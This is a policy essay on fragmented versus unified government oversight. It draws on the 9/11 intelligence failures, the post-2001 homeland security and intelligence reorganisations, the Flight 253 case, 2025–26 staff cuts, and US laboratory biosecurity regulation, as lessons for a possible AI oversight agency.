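The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* identifies failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Fragmentation falls mainly under management. The Commission's *Operational Management* compares the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs for a patient without an attending physician. The Commission regarded poor information sharing as a symptom of this problem. In each case, it argued, nobody had the authority to collect everything the government knew, assign tasks to the agencies and check that they did them.

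Fragmented authority explains the failed search for Mihdhar quite well. Someone with authority across the agencies could have assigned the experienced Cole investigators to it and told Tenet's counterpart at the FBI about Moussaoui. But all the agencies can share a failure of imagination. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never analysed how terrorists might use a plane as a weapon. The Commission thought such an analysis would soon have shown that the terrorists needed a pilot willing to die, which would have made a suspicious flight school student much more interesting.

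The Commission was also wary of duplication. The 9/11 Commission's *How to Do It?* reports that by 2004 several agencies had built separate centres for analysing terrorism, although there were too few experts to staff them. Yet the Commission saw value in agencies using different methods. CIA officers tended to cover a region and FBI agents to pursue a person, and the Commission suggested that combining the two approaches might have found the hijackers. It wanted the agencies to keep doing different work but plan it jointly, and this recommendation led to the reforms of 2004.

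In *The 9/11 Commission Report*, Falkenrath (2004), a former White House homeland security adviser, praised the Commission's history of the attacks but argued that its recommendations didn't follow from the events it described. He also thought it had failed to explain how different policies could have prevented the attacks. Zegart's cases give some support to his first criticism, since better coordination between agencies would not have made FBI managers read the Phoenix memo.

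### Hindsight and unavoidable surprise

The warnings that mattered are easy to pick out after an attack. Roberta Wohlstetter made this point in her study of Pearl Harbor. American officials had evidence of a coming attack but could not distinguish it from everything else they were receiving. Clarke testified that threat warnings before September 11 numbered in the tens of thousands, and probably the hundreds of thousands. Most reports in the summer of 2001 pointed to attacks overseas.

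The judge Richard Posner thought the Commission expected too much from reorganisation. He compared September 11 with earlier surprises, including Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War, and concluded that successful surprise attacks follow "a tried-and-true pattern" that reorganising intelligence is unlikely to disrupt (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy). He believed the government had probably already reached the limits of what it could do to prevent serious surprise attacks (Anderson 2005, *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks*). Posner also argued that centralising intelligence works against competitive analysis, in which different agencies reach their own conclusions (CIA, *Review Uncertain Shield*). This argument is close to Landau's case for redundancy.

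The political scientist Richard Betts likewise held that even the best intelligence systems will have big failures. He preferred small reforms to large ones because he thought improving one part of an intelligence system tends to damage another, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007). He also wrote, in a passage quoted by The American Interest (2007), that the best intelligence is useless if people with the authority to act on it don't use it.

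If Posner and Betts are right, one successful attack is weak evidence that the agencies were badly organised. Zegart gave three replies.

Her first answer is that the CIA had already separated these signals from the noise. In January 2000 it considered the Malaysia meeting important enough to send updates to the FBI director and the national security adviser. It then lost track of people it had singled out. This answer is strong for Mihdhar and Hazmi, and also for Moussaoui, since agents in Minneapolis suspected a hijacking before the attacks. It is weaker for the Phoenix memo, whose author had a different kind of plot in mind.

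She also argues that officials knew al Qaeda was planning a major attack, so they had a good idea of what to look for. However, they did not know the target or the method.

Her last reply is that the CIA missed all eleven of its opportunities, which suggests a deeper problem than bad luck. This argument is much weaker, because anyone who studies a successful plot will find that the agencies missed every chance to stop it. If each plot offered eleven independent chances, and officials had only a 20 per cent probability of taking each one, they would stop about 91 per cent of plots. Someone who investigated one of the others would still find that officials had missed all eleven chances.

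Zegart counts 340 recommendations for improving American intelligence in twelve major unclassified studies from 1991 to 2001. The government successfully carried out 35 and took no action on 268. Experts had therefore identified many of the weaknesses before the attacks, although this doesn't prove that fixing them would have stopped the hijackers.

### The plots that failed

The September 11 record contains no count of the attacks that the divided agencies prevented. Zegart lists twelve Islamist attacks and plots against Americans between 1992 and 2000 that US intelligence knew about. Terrorists carried out seven of them, and an eighth failed because the attackers' boat sank. The FBI stopped a plan to bomb New York landmarks, and Jordanian officials stopped one against hotels and tourist sites. After a bomb-making laboratory accidentally exploded, Philippine police uncovered a plot to blow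 up twelve airliners.

In December 1999 Diana Dean, an American customs inspector, stopped a nervous driver coming off a ferry from Canada. The driver, Ahmed Ressam, had explosives in his car for an attack on Los Angeles airport. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the alert in Washington had played no role in stopping him, although some White House officials later credited their daily meetings about terrorism at the time with preventing attacks. Dean recalled no instruction to watch for terrorists, and she caught Ressam through training, experience and luck. Defenders of overlapping jurisdiction hope for this kind of success, in which an agency with only a small part in counterterrorism finds a man whom the CIA and the FBI had not stopped.

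Twelve cases are too few for a reliable success rate, and the list omits any plots that ended before US intelligence knew about them. Border officials had turned away 97 suspected terrorists by 1998, but how many of them would have attacked is unknown. The United States also had no unified counterterrorism agency whose record could be compared with that of the divided agencies. A unified agency would have missed some plots too, and an inquiry into its mistakes might well have recommended creating a second agency to check its work.

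## What reorganisation did after September 11

Congress responded to the September 11 attacks with two large reorganisations. In 2002 it merged 22 agencies into a new Department of Homeland Security. Two years later it created a Director of National Intelligence to lead the intelligence agencies, although most of them stayed in their existing departments. Both laws passed easily but produced organisations with serious weaknesses, as political scientists who study how governments create agencies would have expected.

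### Why politicians create weak agencies

Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that American politicians do not design agencies mainly to be effective. The groups that win a fight over a new agency know their opponents may be in power within a few years, so they protect the agency with detailed rules and deadlines. These make it harder for a hostile president to redirect the agency, but also harder for its own staff to run it. The losers usually have enough votes to force a compromise, and they ask for features that weaken the agency from the start. Presidents want agencies they can control.

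The 1970 workplace safety law is one of Moe's examples. Unions wanted the Labor Department to set the rules, inspect workplaces and punish violations. Business groups thought the department was too close to the unions, and Congress compromised by letting a separate commission decide disputed penalties.

In *Flawed by Design* (1999), Zegart argued that national security agencies turn out badly for somewhat different reasons. Few interest groups care how the government organises its spies, and legislators win few votes by working on it, so the main struggle is between the president and the existing departments. In 1947 the armed services, the State Department and the FBI all had intelligence work to protect. President Truman cared more about unifying the armed services, and he accepted a CIA with little power over the other agencies. The intelligence official Patrick Neary notes in *Intelligence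 Reform, 2001–2009* (2010) that a 1949 study found the head of the CIA could not effectively manage both his own agency and the others. Congress did not separate the two jobs until 2004.

Congress also creates overlapping programmes without meaning to. In *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, Doran blames committees with overlapping subjects. A committee gains influence by creating a programme it will oversee, even if another committee already has one for the same purpose. Committees can also block amendments and dominate the final negotiations between the House and the Senate, so a majority that wanted to remove the duplicates would struggle to do it. Doran cites a GAO count of 82 programmes to improve teacher quality and 47 for job training.

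Landau defended a different kind of redundancy. Committees that each want their own programme don't ask where a backup would be most useful, so Congress can end up with dozens of programmes for teachers and only one office testing for a deadly danger. Doran does see value in overlapping committees, because their members become experts and offer Congress competing ideas. He would keep the committees' jurisdictions but limit their procedural powers, so that several could design a programme without Congress having to carry out every design.

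### The Homeland Security merger

After the attacks, President Bush created a small White House office under Tom Ridge, who had little formal power over the departments. The administration said Ridge had all the authority he needed because he sometimes saw the president three or more times a day. Many members of Congress wanted a department instead, with a budget they controlled and a secretary who had to answer to them. Bush opposed the idea until June 2002, then proposed a department much larger than anyone else had suggested. He signed the law creating the Department of Homeland Security in November, and most of the agencies moved into it in March 2003, with more than 170,000 employees.

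The new secretary could give orders to the agencies responsible for customs, immigration, airport security, the coast and disaster relief, but not to the FBI or the CIA, which had missed most of the leads to the September 11 plot. The law entitled him to other agencies' information about terrorist threats and gave him an office to analyse it. But in January 2003 Bush announced a separate centre, under the director of the CIA, to combine that information. The department could act on a warning, for example by stopping a traveller at the border, but it depended on others to produce the warning.

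#### Older duties

*Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) argues that Bush changed his mind and wanted such a large department partly to avoid losing a major legislative battle, and partly because he saw a chance to advance domestic policies unrelated to terrorism. He gave the agencies new security duties without new budgets, so they had to take money and people from their older work. For example, if 30 of an agency's 100 ship safety inspectors start checking for terrorists instead, safety inspections fall by 30 per cent, although nobody has repealed a safety rule or had to defend doing so.

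Cohen and colleagues conclude that Bush seems to have achieved these aims at the expense of homeland security. His motives are hard to prove, but agencies' older duties could suffer regardless. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this if Congress pays more attention to terrorism than to anything else an agency does.

The Coast Guard, the department's largest bureau at the time, also had duties to protect the environment and keep boats safe. According to Cuellar's *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security*, a bipartisan group of legislators foresaw that these duties would suffer and tried to keep the Coast Guard out of the department. They failed, and budget changes and new missions then put pressure on its regulatory work.

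#### Hurricane Katrina

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was independent before the merger. In August 2005, two and a half years after it joined the department, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and killed more than a thousand people along the Gulf Coast. FEMA was slow to get supplies and buses to the city. Its director, Michael Brown, said the department had taken money and authority that his agency needed. FEMA was also an odd fit for a department mainly concerned with al Qaeda. Perrow (2006), in *The Disaster after 9/11*, a critique of both reorganisations, notes that FEMA was small and that its earlier work on terrorism had covered only domestic political radicals.

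But the merger may not explain the failure. FEMA had also responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was independent. In 2004, after it had joined the department, it handled four hurricanes in Florida without a comparable failure. In New Orleans, levees built by the Army Corps of Engineers gave way, and the mayor ordered a mandatory evacuation only the day before the storm. Brown also had an obvious reason to blame the department. The merger probably made a weak response worse, but no one can say by how much.

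In 2006, within four years of voting to merge FEMA into the Department of Homeland Security, Congress partly undid the merger. It left FEMA in the department but restored some of its independence by making its head the president's principal adviser on emergencies and barring the secretary from substantially reducing the agency's functions.

#### Oversight by Congress

Congress merged the agencies but not the committees that oversaw them. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security were appearing before 88 committees and subcommittees, and later counts exceeded 100. About twenty years after the department's creation, Welder and Kwon, in *There's just one Department of Homeland Security*, called consolidating this oversight the only major recommendation of the Commission that the government had not carried out. Doran's theory explains why, since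 any committee that gave up its share of oversight would lose influence. The Mercatus Center argues that the extra layers of bureaucracy and overlapping oversight also changed how Congress influences FEMA.

### The intelligence act of 2004

Before 2004 the director of central intelligence ran the CIA and nominally led all the intelligence agencies. Most of those agencies belonged to other departments, especially the Pentagon, and got their money from them. The 9/11 Commission recommended a separate national director with control over budgets, staff and senior appointments.

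The Senate voted 96 to 2 for a bill that came close to this. It would have let the new director move money and people to meet new threats without asking any department. The House passed a weaker bill. Neary writes that Duncan Hunter, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, seemed to be speaking for Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who stood to lose some of his control over intelligence. This was the struggle Zegart's theory predicts, and the departments won a good part of it. Lederman's *Restructuring the Intelligence Community* describes the final compromise, which the table summarises.

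| Power | Old director | New director | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose the budget | Shared the decision with the defence secretary for the Pentagon's agencies | Decides alone what to propose to the president | The money still reaches most agencies through their departments |
| Move money | Needed the department's consent | Can move up to $150 million a year from an agency without consent | Must be less than 5 per cent of the agency's intelligence money and must not end a purchasing programme |
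| Move staff | Needed the department's consent | Can move 100 people to a new centre in its first year | Later moves follow procedures agreed with the departments |
| Choose agency heads | Could object to the defence secretary's candidates, but the secretary could go ahead | Can block those candidates | The departments still propose them |
| Run an agency | Ran the CIA | Leads all the agencies but runs none of them | Depends on others to carry out decisions |

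Critics feared that a director without an agency would be as weak as the White House "drug czar", who has little say over what departments spend on drug policy. Lederman replied that the comparison was wrong because the new director had power over budgets. He likened the job to a chief executive's, who leads a company without running any single part of it.

The act also contained section 1018, under which the president's guidelines could not "abrogate the statutory responsibilities" of the heads of departments. An agency that disliked one of the director's initiatives could claim that the initiative infringed on its secretary's authority, and refuse to take part while the lawyers argued. Neary reports that the Pentagon and the Justice Department resisted most. In July 2008, more than three and a half years after signing the act, Bush allowed only cabinet secretaries themselves to raise this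 objection.

Section 1018 did not protect the CIA, which belongs to no department. Some CIA lawyers still claimed that the agency did not work for the new director. When Neary said in presentations that it did, CIA staff would politely correct him afterwards.

#### The National Counterterrorism Center

Bush had already created the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) by executive order, building on the centre he announced in 2003. The act gave it a permanent legal basis and two main jobs. One part of the centre analyses terrorism intelligence from every agency. Another plans the whole government's counterterrorism operations and proposes which department should do what.

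The National Counterterrorism Center cannot order a department to carry out a plan. The 9/11 Commission wanted to give the center's director influence by letting him help choose senior counterterrorism officials in the departments, but Congress did not give him that role. Instead, he can advise the president on the departments' counterterrorism budgets. He reports to the Director of National Intelligence on analysis and directly to the president on plans.

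The CIA kept its own terrorism analysts, so two organisations could now examine the same evidence. *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence* (O'Connell, 2006) treats this kind of choice as a trade-off between unification and redundancy. Unifying agencies makes it easier to combine information and hold someone responsible for mistakes, but it gives up some of the backup that Landau valued. The 2004 act combined both approaches, with one centre that could see everything and a second group of analysts at the CIA. The same trade-off applies to congressional oversight.

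### The attempted bombing of Flight 253

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up Northwest Airlines Flight 253 as it approached Detroit. His device caught fire but did not explode, and the crew restrained him. Al Qaeda's branch in Yemen had organised the attack.

The government had received several warnings. On 18 November, Abdulmutallab's father told American embassy officers in Nigeria that extremists might be influencing his son, who had planned to go to Yemen. Intelligence agencies also had reports about the Yemeni group's plans and about a partly identified man who was probably Abdulmutallab. Embassy officials recommended putting him on the no-fly list. Officials at the CIA and the NCTC decided there was too little evidence and entered him only in a general database. The State Department misspelled his name, so it believed at first that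 he had no valid visa.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists 14 points of failure. The table groups them by agency, which the committee did not do.

| Agency | Points | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 5 | Did not send reports to all the right offices; one office did not search other databases; held back a key report until after the attack; another office searched too narrowly for the name; analysts did not connect the reports |
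| NCTC | 2 | Analysts did not connect the reports; watchlist staff did no further research |
| NSA | 2 | Did not pursue chances to collect more; did not nominate him for a watchlist |
| FBI | 1 | A wrongly configured computer account kept an analyst from seeing relevant reports |
| State Department | 1 | Did not revoke his visa |
| Several agencies, or not specified | 3 | Left him off the watchlists; did not connect or pass on reports that partly identified him; concentrated on attacks in Yemen |

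#### A failure of sharing or of analysis?

A White House review (2010) concluded that information sharing was not the problem, because analysts at both the CIA and the NCTC had access to all the relevant reports. Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, who had led the 9/11 Commission, agreed that the failure was one of analysis, according to ASIS's *9-11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010).

The Senate committee, however, found that analysts elsewhere who followed Yemen might have made the connection if the CIA had sent out its key report sooner. Two of its members, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, had taken part in Congress's inquiry into September 11 and thought that some of the same failures had returned. Both views can be right, because the CIA and the NCTC each had enough information to identify Abdulmutallab, and wider sharing would still have given more people a chance to do it.

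#### Why two groups of analysts missed the same plot

The White House called the overlap between the CIA and the NCTC "intentional redundancy" and said it should have provided an extra layer of protection. It didn't, partly because analysts at both were concentrating on attacks inside Yemen, where the group seemed most dangerous, and gave less thought to an attack on the United States.

Both also had poor search tools. FAS's *Intelligence Lessons from the 2009 Fort Hood Shooting* summarises a review by a panel led by John McLaughlin, a former acting head of the CIA. NCTC analysts had access to more than 28 databases and systems, most with a separate log-on, and had to search each one before they could look for connections. With 28 databases, two halves of a warning stored in different ones could be in any of 378 pairs. The search software also couldn't handle simple mistakes, such as a misspelling.

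There are signs of shirking as well. The Senate committee found that no agency thought it was responsible for tracking every terrorist threat. The NCTC told the committee that "no one entity" had sole responsibility for connecting the dots or for failing to do so. It said this after the attack, so it may have been an excuse, but it described its role to the committee's staff in much the same way. Its daily threat reports followed only the most serious threats, no single office there examined the rest, and nobody there had the job of following up a lead like the one on Abdulmutallab.

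Chambliss and Burr still valued the overlap as a check on mistakes and wanted to keep it, but with one agency ultimately responsible. In April 2010 Dennis Blair, then the intelligence director, issued a directive that assigned particular duties to each of the main counterterrorism offices. The McLaughlin panel was less happy with the overlap, and thought the rivalry between the CIA's counterterrorism centre and the NCTC had gone "beyond healthy competition" and was wasting both organisations' energy. Much of the tension was about the president's daily intelligence briefing, including who would lead the writing of it.

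### Did the reforms make detection better?

Some intelligence officials blamed the reforms for the failure, according to HuffPost. The White House review said instead that the old barriers to sharing information had largely gone and that the government had stopped countless other plots. Outsiders cannot check how many plots were stopped, but in September 2009 the NSA intercepted an email from Najibullah Zazi, who was planning to bomb the New York subway, and passed the lead to the FBI, which stopped him. Before September 11, the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations might well have delayed such a lead.

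The cases of Mihdhar and Abdulmutallab also suggest that information sharing improved. In 2000 and 2001, the CIA knew about Mihdhar's visa for about nineteen months before anyone put him on a watchlist. In 2009, analysts at two agencies had access to the warning from Abdulmutallab's father within about five weeks, although they did not use it.

It is much harder to show that reorganisation caused the improvement. Congress removed much of the legal basis for the wall in October 2001, and an appeals court upheld the change in November 2002, before either reorganisation took effect. Agencies also had more money and a strong reason to cooperate. Neary, who called the agencies "fundamentally unreformed", thought the country was safer in 2010 than in 2001 but gave most of the credit to a rough doubling of intelligence spending.

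Neary's examples show how an agency can accept a reform and change very little. The act called for intelligence officers to work outside their own agencies, because a similar rule had helped the military services cooperate. But the CIA, the NSA and a third agency each counted more than 500 of their own internal jobs as outside experience. The director's office also started a month-long course to train new analysts from different agencies together. Some agencies refused to take part, and the course was made optional and cut to two weeks. Analysts got a shared online workspace, but no agency treated the conclusions they agreed on there as official.

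Neary wanted a stronger director and had worked in the director's office, so he may have exaggerated the need for one. But much of his evidence is specific rules and numbers that an agency could have disputed. His account also fits what happened in 2009, when the NCTC had access to the evidence and a legal duty to analyse it but had not organised its staff to do so.

### Cuts in 2025 and 2026

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) had about 2,000 employees at the start of President Trump's second term. By July 2026 it had little more than half as many, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In 2025 its director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a plan to cut nearly half the staff and dissolve three centres dealing with foreign influence, cyber threats, and biological and other weapons. Two of the three covered dangers that AI could make worse. 6abc's *Gabbard to slash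 Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%* reports that the centres' work went to other parts of the office.

In June 2026 Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing finance regulator with no national security experience, acting director of national intelligence and told him to start removing staff. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* reports that the first cuts spared the counterterrorism staff. But *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (DiMolfetta, 2026) found that the cuts had reached work central to the office's purpose.

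Supporters of the cuts had a reasonable complaint, since Congress had intended a small coordinating office. Tom Cotton, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed a limit of 650 full-time employees, and some Democrats accepted that the office could be smaller, according to MeriTalk. John Sipher, a former CIA officer who wanted to abolish the office, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that shrinking it made sense, but not in this way.

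The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as director in July. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) describes sweeping changes that Clayton made to undo his predecessors' work. By November he was asking some former staff to return, starting with those lent by other intelligence agencies, according to an NBC News report quoted in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026). The NCTC still exists and lost fewer people in June than other parts of the office. But an ODNI list of leaders shows that it had only an acting director in mid-2026, and under Gabbard's plan it took on drug trafficking as well as terrorism. If it got no extra staff for this, its counterterrorism work could suffer, as the Coast Guard's older work did.

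The Department of Homeland Security has tried to shrink FEMA as well as CISA. In August 2026 GAO found that FEMA had cut staff without considering the effect on future disasters (Newhouse 2026, *FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects on future disaster response*). In September a federal judge ruled that a plan to cut FEMA's workforce by half violated the protections Congress had given the agency (Williams 2026, *Judge rules Trump administration plan to cut FEMA workforce in half*). The department's secretary, Markwayne Mullin, argued that better technology would let FEMA manage with fewer people (Heckman 2026, *DHS secretary defends smaller FEMA workforce after judge challenges 50% staffing cut*).

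### What a new AI agency would pay for the move

A new AI agency would probably detect less at first than the offices it replaced. When the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) moved across Washington to an air force base, it lost at least a tenth of its staff, largely because of the longer commute, and it lost more when it moved back two years later. AI testers can easily find work at the companies whose models they test, so a badly managed move could drive out a larger share of them. The agency would also have to rebuild secure computer systems, renew agreements with the companies, and settle which powers other departments kept. Suppose the existing offices catch 60 per cent of dangerous models, and the new agency will eventually catch 75 per cent but catches only 40 per cent during a two-year transition. If dangerous models appear at a steady rate, the agency will need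 two years and eight months after the transition to make up for what it missed. It might not stay at full strength that long, since ODNI lost nearly half its staff in about eighteen months.

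## Biosecurity: dangerous laboratories and disease surveillance

American agencies have shared responsibility for dangerous pathogens for much longer than for AI. Laboratories have had many accidents in that time, most of which hurt nobody, and new diseases appear regularly. Biosecurity therefore offers more cases to learn from than a single disaster like September 11. The agencies have to both prevent laboratories from losing or releasing pathogens and notice when a disease begins to spread.

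### What the Select Agent Program covers

In the 1990s an American obtained the plague bacterium by mail order. Congress responded in 1996 by telling the health department to regulate transfers of dangerous pathogens. After someone posted anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001, Congress extended the rules to anyone who keeps or uses such pathogens, and gave the agriculture department similar powers over threats to animals and plants.

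The health department, through the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the agriculture department, through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. A "select agent" is a pathogen or toxin on the program's list, which had 66 entries in March 2017, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017). The CDC regulates those that threaten people, such as Ebola, and APHIS regulates those that threaten animals or crops, such as foot-and-mouth disease. Both agencies regulate the few, including anthrax, that fall into both groups.

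A laboratory must register before it works with a select agent. The FBI checks the laboratory's staff, and inspectors visit before each three-year registration and at least once in between, sometimes without warning. The select agent program can suspend or revoke a registration. At the end of 2016, the program oversaw 276 laboratories, 238 of them registered with the CDC.

These powers are strong, but they apply only to listed agents. HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium are not select agents, so a laboratory can keep both without registering. Dead anthrax is not covered either, so it is very important to be sure that a sample is dead. Inspectors work from a register, so they have no reason to visit a laboratory that never signed up.

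### Six problems that inspectors did not find

The table lists six laboratory failures from 2014 to 2022, who noticed each one and who should have prevented or caught it.

| Problem | Who noticed | Whose job it had been |
|---|---|---|
| CDC staff handled live anthrax that they thought was dead, June 2014 | The CDC laboratory that had prepared it, by chance | That laboratory; APHIS led inspections of CDC laboratories |
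| The CDC sent out a mild bird flu virus contaminated with the deadly H5N1 strain, 2014 | The agriculture department laboratory that received it | The CDC's influenza laboratory |
| Decades-old vials of smallpox lay in a government storage room, July 2014 | Staff clearing out the room | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose room it was |
| An army site in Utah shipped live anthrax for 12 years, May 2015 | A private laboratory that received a sample | The army's scientists; the Select Agent Program oversaw their site |
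| A private laboratory repeatedly sent toxic ricin to a federal training centre, November 2016 | The Department of Homeland Security, which ran the centre | The private laboratory |
| A company kept infectious samples in an unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, California, December 2022 | A city code enforcement officer | No federal agency had to look for such a laboratory |

In the first case, CDC scientists in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with a chemical, saw no growth after 24 hours, and sent the material to colleagues who worked with less protection. About a week later someone noticed bacteria growing on plates that the staff had meant to destroy. Dozens of workers may have breathed in anthrax, but none fell ill.

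In the bird flu case, a second agency caught a mistake, but its warning was slow to reach the CDC's leaders. The agriculture department's laboratory told the CDC's influenza laboratory about the contamination in May, but the leaders didn't hear of it until July. They then acted quickly. According to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*, the CDC announced on 11 July that it had stopped shipping its most hazardous materials.

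Dugway Proving Ground, the Utah site, sent live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories around the world. GAO credits the Defense Department with discovering this, but a private laboratory in Maryland raised the first alarm after it grew bacteria from a sample that should have been dead. The other recipients had little reason to test samples whose paperwork listed them as harmless, so they all relied on a single check at Dugway.

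The Select Agent Program told GAO that it doesn't verify laboratory procedures because that is the laboratories' responsibility. It tightened its rules on methods for killing pathogens only in January 2017, and before then it couldn't have known how often those methods failed. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that the total number of failures from 2003 to 2015 was unknown, partly because the program's incident forms had no question about them.

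In Reedley, a code enforcement officer noticed a garden hose coming out of a supposedly empty warehouse. Infection Control Today (2026) reports that authorities found about 20 infectious samples, including HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, and about 1,000 mice. A House committee later reported that local officials had struggled for months to get help from the CDC. The CDC said it had found no evidence of select agents, which may explain why it did so little. In early 2026 authorities were investigating a similar laboratory in Las Vegas, reportedly tied to the man linked to the Reedley laboratory.

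Inspectors found none of these six problems, but this is an unfair measure of their work, because there is no famous incident when an inspector finds a faulty procedure and the laboratory fixes it. The cases do show how useful it can be for someone else to handle the same material. In three of the six, the recipient raised the alarm. Nobody had appointed these recipients as a backup, and they were testing or using the samples for their own reasons.

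The government also had trouble seeing patterns across accidents. Some departments did not report inspection results to their senior officials because no rule required it. GAO, quoted by HSToday, warned that these officials could therefore miss when lapses that "appear to be isolated incidents point to systemic weaknesses".

### Fragmentation and lack of independence

GAO has made two criticisms of laboratory oversight: nobody is responsible for the whole system, and agencies inspect themselves. The two are easy to confuse, but fixing one problem can make the other worse.

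GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) reported that the number of laboratories working with dangerous pathogens had grown rapidly since 2001 because each agency built or paid for the ones it wanted. GAO asked the national security adviser to choose a single body to work out how many laboratories the country needed, what combined risk they posed and what standards they should meet. This body would not have replaced the CDC or APHIS. White House security staff did not reply until 2012, when they disagreed with the recommendation, and GAO closed it as not implemented.

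Laboratories that each look safe can pose a large combined risk. If each of 276 laboratories independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious release in a given year, the chance of at least one such release that year is about 24 per cent. An agency deciding whether to build one more laboratory might reasonably accept the 1 in 1,000 risk, and the official who approves it never has to consider the combined risk.

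GAO's 2017 report made the second criticism, that the CDC and APHIS both own laboratories they are supposed to regulate. Many of the experts GAO consulted doubted that either agency could be fully independent when inspecting its own laboratories. The agencies' solution, a sensible one, was to inspect each other's. In 2012 they agreed that APHIS would lead inspections of CDC laboratories, and in March 2015 that the CDC would lead inspections of laboratories owned by the agriculture department.

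APHIS then led at least three inspections of its own department's laboratories that year. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the change to the agreement. This was carelessness, and a process for checking who leads each inspection would have prevented it. Merging the two agencies would have been a poor remedy, because it would have removed the independence that having two agencies made possible and left one agency inspecting all its own laboratories.

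Britain has gone further towards making its laboratory regulator independent, but it still divides responsibility for safety and security. The Health and Safety Executive regulates laboratory safety and isn't part of the same agency as any laboratory it oversees, while a counterterrorism office handles security for the most dangerous pathogens. In Canada, by contrast, the regulator is in the same department as some of the laboratories it regulates. The United States dealt with a similar conflict in nuclear power in 1974, when Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission because it was both promoting the industry and regulating it.

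Independence also has drawbacks. American inspectors sometimes ask CDC or APHIS scientists for help with an unfamiliar technique, which would be harder for an outside regulator. Agencies are also sometimes strict with their own laboratories. When GAO reviewed security at five of the highest-risk laboratories in 2008, three had all or nearly all of the main controls because the agencies that owned or controlled them required more than the Select Agent rules did. The other two had fewer controls, but the CDC had still approved them.

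A single, independent agency could still look for the wrong things. Experts told GAO that the program paid more attention to theft than to accidents, although laboratories had reported no thefts since 2003. Inspectors counted vials, even though a thief could take a few cells from a vial and grow more without changing the count. They also spent time checking that a nickname such as "Rob" matched a registered "Robert". APHIS officials explained that checking a lock is much easier than checking whether people carry out a procedure safely. The officials also feared neglecting the program's original purpose, which was to stop terrorists when Congress created it.

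### Rules for risky research since 2025

The Select Agent Program regulates who holds a pathogen. Other rules cover experiments that could make one more dangerous, for example by helping it spread or escape the immune system. Officials call the riskiest of these "dangerous gain-of-function research". Until recently this work was also subject to a kind of self-inspection, because the agencies that funded it decided how to review it.

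In May 2025 President Trump ordered funding agencies to pause or review gain-of-function research projects and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a new policy. On 28 July 2026, almost 15 months after the order, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced the *U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which the NIH director described as the first explicit federal ban on this research (Salgado, 2026, *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*).

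*Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, gives the fullest account of the new US policy. The policy bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including reviving extinct pathogens, such as the 1918 influenza virus, and creating "mirror life", microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. It seems to apply to every pathogen instead of a fixed list. An independent board will review any project that might fall under the ban, and researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new grants for five years.

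The board makes the system more independent, but researchers and universities must still recognise risky projects and submit them, which they may struggle to do. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) also mentions supporters of tighter regulation who think the vague wording could complicate the rules.

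These complaints point to a trade-off. Scientists can see from a list exactly what the rules cover, but a list misses anything new. A rule based on dangerous properties can cover a pathogen that nobody has made yet, but careful people may disagree about whether it applies. About 40 projects that agencies paused in 2025 remained on hold under the new policy, and roughly half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Agencies had another 120 days, until late November 2026, to issue detailed guidance.

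The policy also works mainly through federal funding, so it has little power over private laboratories. According to Huxiu, the administration wants a law to cover privately funded research. A new policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA has the same limit. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls it workable for federally funded science but says only Congress can close the gap for everyone else. In August, NIH proposed extending its safety rules from genetic engineering to all biological hazards (*Request for Comment*, 2026). None of this would have helped anyone find the warehouse in Reedley, because its owners weren't applying for grants.

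### Why the National Biosurveillance Integration Center got so little data

A disease outbreak can first appear as sick animals, unusual hospital visits or a contaminated food shipment, and different agencies collect information on each. In 2007 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to run a National Biosurveillance Integration Center to combine this information. The center is the closest American counterpart to an office that would collect every agency's evidence about a dangerous AI model.

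Eight years later, GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) surveyed 19 departments and agencies that worked with the center. Only five shared raw data with it. Three had lent it a member of staff, and two regularly joined its daily call.

The agencies gave GAO several reasons:

- The CDC got much of its data from states, under agreements that limited what it could pass on. It could remove personal details first, but by then the data were often too old to act on.
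- The FDA could not share some information about contaminated food and drugs because it was commercially confidential.
- The Department of Veterans Affairs had to protect its patients' medical records.
- One agency feared that its data could damage agricultural trade or alarm the public if it shared them too widely.
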